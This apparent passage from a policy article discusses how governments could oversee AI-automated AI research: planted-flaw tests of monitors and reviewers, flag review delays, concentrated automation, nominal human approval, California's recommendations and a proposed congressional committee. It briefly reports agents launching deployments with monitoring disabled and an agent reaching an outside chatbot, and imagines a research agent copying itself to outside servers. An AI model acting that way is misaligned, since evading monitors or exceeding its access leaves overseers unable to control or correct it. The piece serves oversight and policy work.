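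Planted flaws, like the planted sabotage attempts in GovAI's March paper, would show how well the whole review system works. American airports similarly project fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that security staff watch, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results the regulator already knows. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. Those people matter most when monitoring fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents launched deployments with the monitoring disabled.

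The measure counts a flaw as caught if a monitor flags it, even if nobody reads the flag. If a company plants 1,000 flaws, monitors flag 900 and people find another 10, the reported miss rate is 9 percent. But people at Anthropic read only about one flag in 2,000, so most of those 900 flaws might never reach anyone who could act on them. A company should therefore also report how many of the planted flaws somebody fixed. Even that would probably overstate how well the system works, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

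The time measure partly fills the gap. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September, most of the delay came after a person had begun to review the flag, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. Officials could also use review times to tell when a company is losing control of an incident. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. The company would surely add reviewers, but it might also let agents settle the flags. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

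### What an average can hide

Company-wide figures on automation can conceal a line of research that AI runs almost by itself. For example, a company with four research projects, each made up of 25 equally large tasks, would report 26 percent automation if AI led 26 of the 100 tasks. The figure would be the same whether AI led six or seven tasks in each project, with people still doing most of the work in all four, or led all 25 tasks in one project and a single task in another.

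In the second case, AI could be improving AI within that one project while people only supervised and approved. If the project involved training the next model, a fault could pass into that model with little human work to expose it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a level for each type of task and a warning for any project that AI leads throughout.

Anthropic reported finding no measured part of its research in which Claude was fully autonomous, which limits how far this could have gone by September. But a project in which AI leads every task doesn't have to be fully autonomous, because a person can still approve the results. A company would also have to decide where one project ends and another begins, and could avoid the warning by including a task that people still lead.

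The more computing power agents control, the more they could do with their autonomy. An agent that only makes code run faster has little influence on the next model, but one with thousands of chips and access to training runs could shape both the model and its tests. A government should therefore worry more about a small project with large resources than about a fully automated one that can't run anything important.

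### Real and nominal approval

The authorisation measures address a problem unresolved since 2025, when Clymer and colleagues noted that nobody had settled what counted as meaningful human approval. The list of decisions reserved for people comes first, because outsiders don't know which decisions companies have promised to leave to people. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", without specifying which.

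A person may still approve whatever an agent proposes. In a recent trial, researchers secretly told people's AI agents to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. This suggests that a person's approval is weak evidence of independent judgement, though how worrying the result is depends on how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

Planting flawed proposals would test whether managers scrutinize the plans they approve. If agents submitted 20 plans for large training runs, each with a serious fault, and managers rejected 18, the managers would clearly be paying attention. If they rejected only three, the company's list of reserved decisions would have little effect. The test would take up senior people's time, and the faults would have to be realistic but possible to spot. It still improves on earlier proposals because it measures whether approval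 works without requiring anyone to define it.

Breach reports are the weakest of the seven measures because they depend on the company noticing that an agent made a forbidden decision and then admitting it.

### California's recommendations

California may act on some of these proposals before Congress does. In a September order, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on outside evaluators, emergency shutdowns and wider reporting of incidents, including "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He vetoed a bill in 2024 that included mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement.

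The California Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Pistillo and colleagues write that the agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels similar to Anthropic's. CalMatters instead describes a requirement that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Computing power is easier to verify because companies already track their chips, but only automation levels show who directs the work, and assigning them requires judgement. A law requiring both disclosures would let officials see a small group of highly autonomous agents as well as a large group of closely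 supervised ones.

The agency also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, though what the limit covers would depend on the definition. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input, which would exclude everything Anthropic reported in September. CalMatters describes a power to limit the use of AI to design AI, which could cover much of what the leading companies already do. Legislators would have to choose between a narrow limit that applies to almost nothing yet and a broad one that might restrict ordinary programming tools.

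Other recommendations would close gaps in California's SB 53. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Licensed verifiers would test models against state standards throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. California might also assign evaluators to companies itself, which would ease the pressure Saurous described because evaluators would no longer need to please clients to get more work.

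Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A research agent that had begun copying itself to outside servers might meet California's test before anyone could show that a disaster was near.

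None of this is binding, and the legislature could not take up new bills until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, may have to decide whether to sign them.

### A special committee of Congress

In November, the Center for American Progress argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger of automated research was serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. It proposed a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both the House and the Senate. The proposal responded specifically to automated research, while most similar proposals concerned AI in general.

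Several Democrats had suggested committees of a single chamber. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one on 9 September and Senator Ben Ray Luján on 24 September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján argued that AI falls under too many existing committees, from national security to energy, for any of them to follow it properly. His committee would hold hearings, coordinate the others and recommend policies. House Democrats were considering a House committee if they won the chamber in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

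Baird preferred a bipartisan commission that would bring in people from outside government. She compared it to the commissions that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and that investigated the September 11 attacks. A commission could include people who understand how AI companies work, but its members couldn't vote on a bill, and Congress could ignore its advice.

A joint committee's powers depend on the measure that creates it. The most useful power for overseeing automated research would be the power to demand documents and testimony. Members could then demand the evidence missing from METR's public assessment of Anthropic and question the engineers who approve agents' work. They could hear commercially sensitive evidence in private, which would address the companies' main objection to publication.

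The committee would also need a way to get its proposals to a vote. When Congress created a joint committee in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit, it required both chambers to vote, without amendments, on any plan the committee approved. The committee's members, half from each party, failed to agree on a plan.

Lack of a committee wasn't the main obstacle. The House Energy and Commerce Committee already had two of the relevant bills and hadn't voted on either, and earlier working groups on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. A joint committee could give members of both chambers the same evidence about what companies' agents were doing, but it couldn't make House leaders who opposed mandatory rules bring a bill to the floor unless Congress guaranteed a vote, as it did for the joint committee in 2011.
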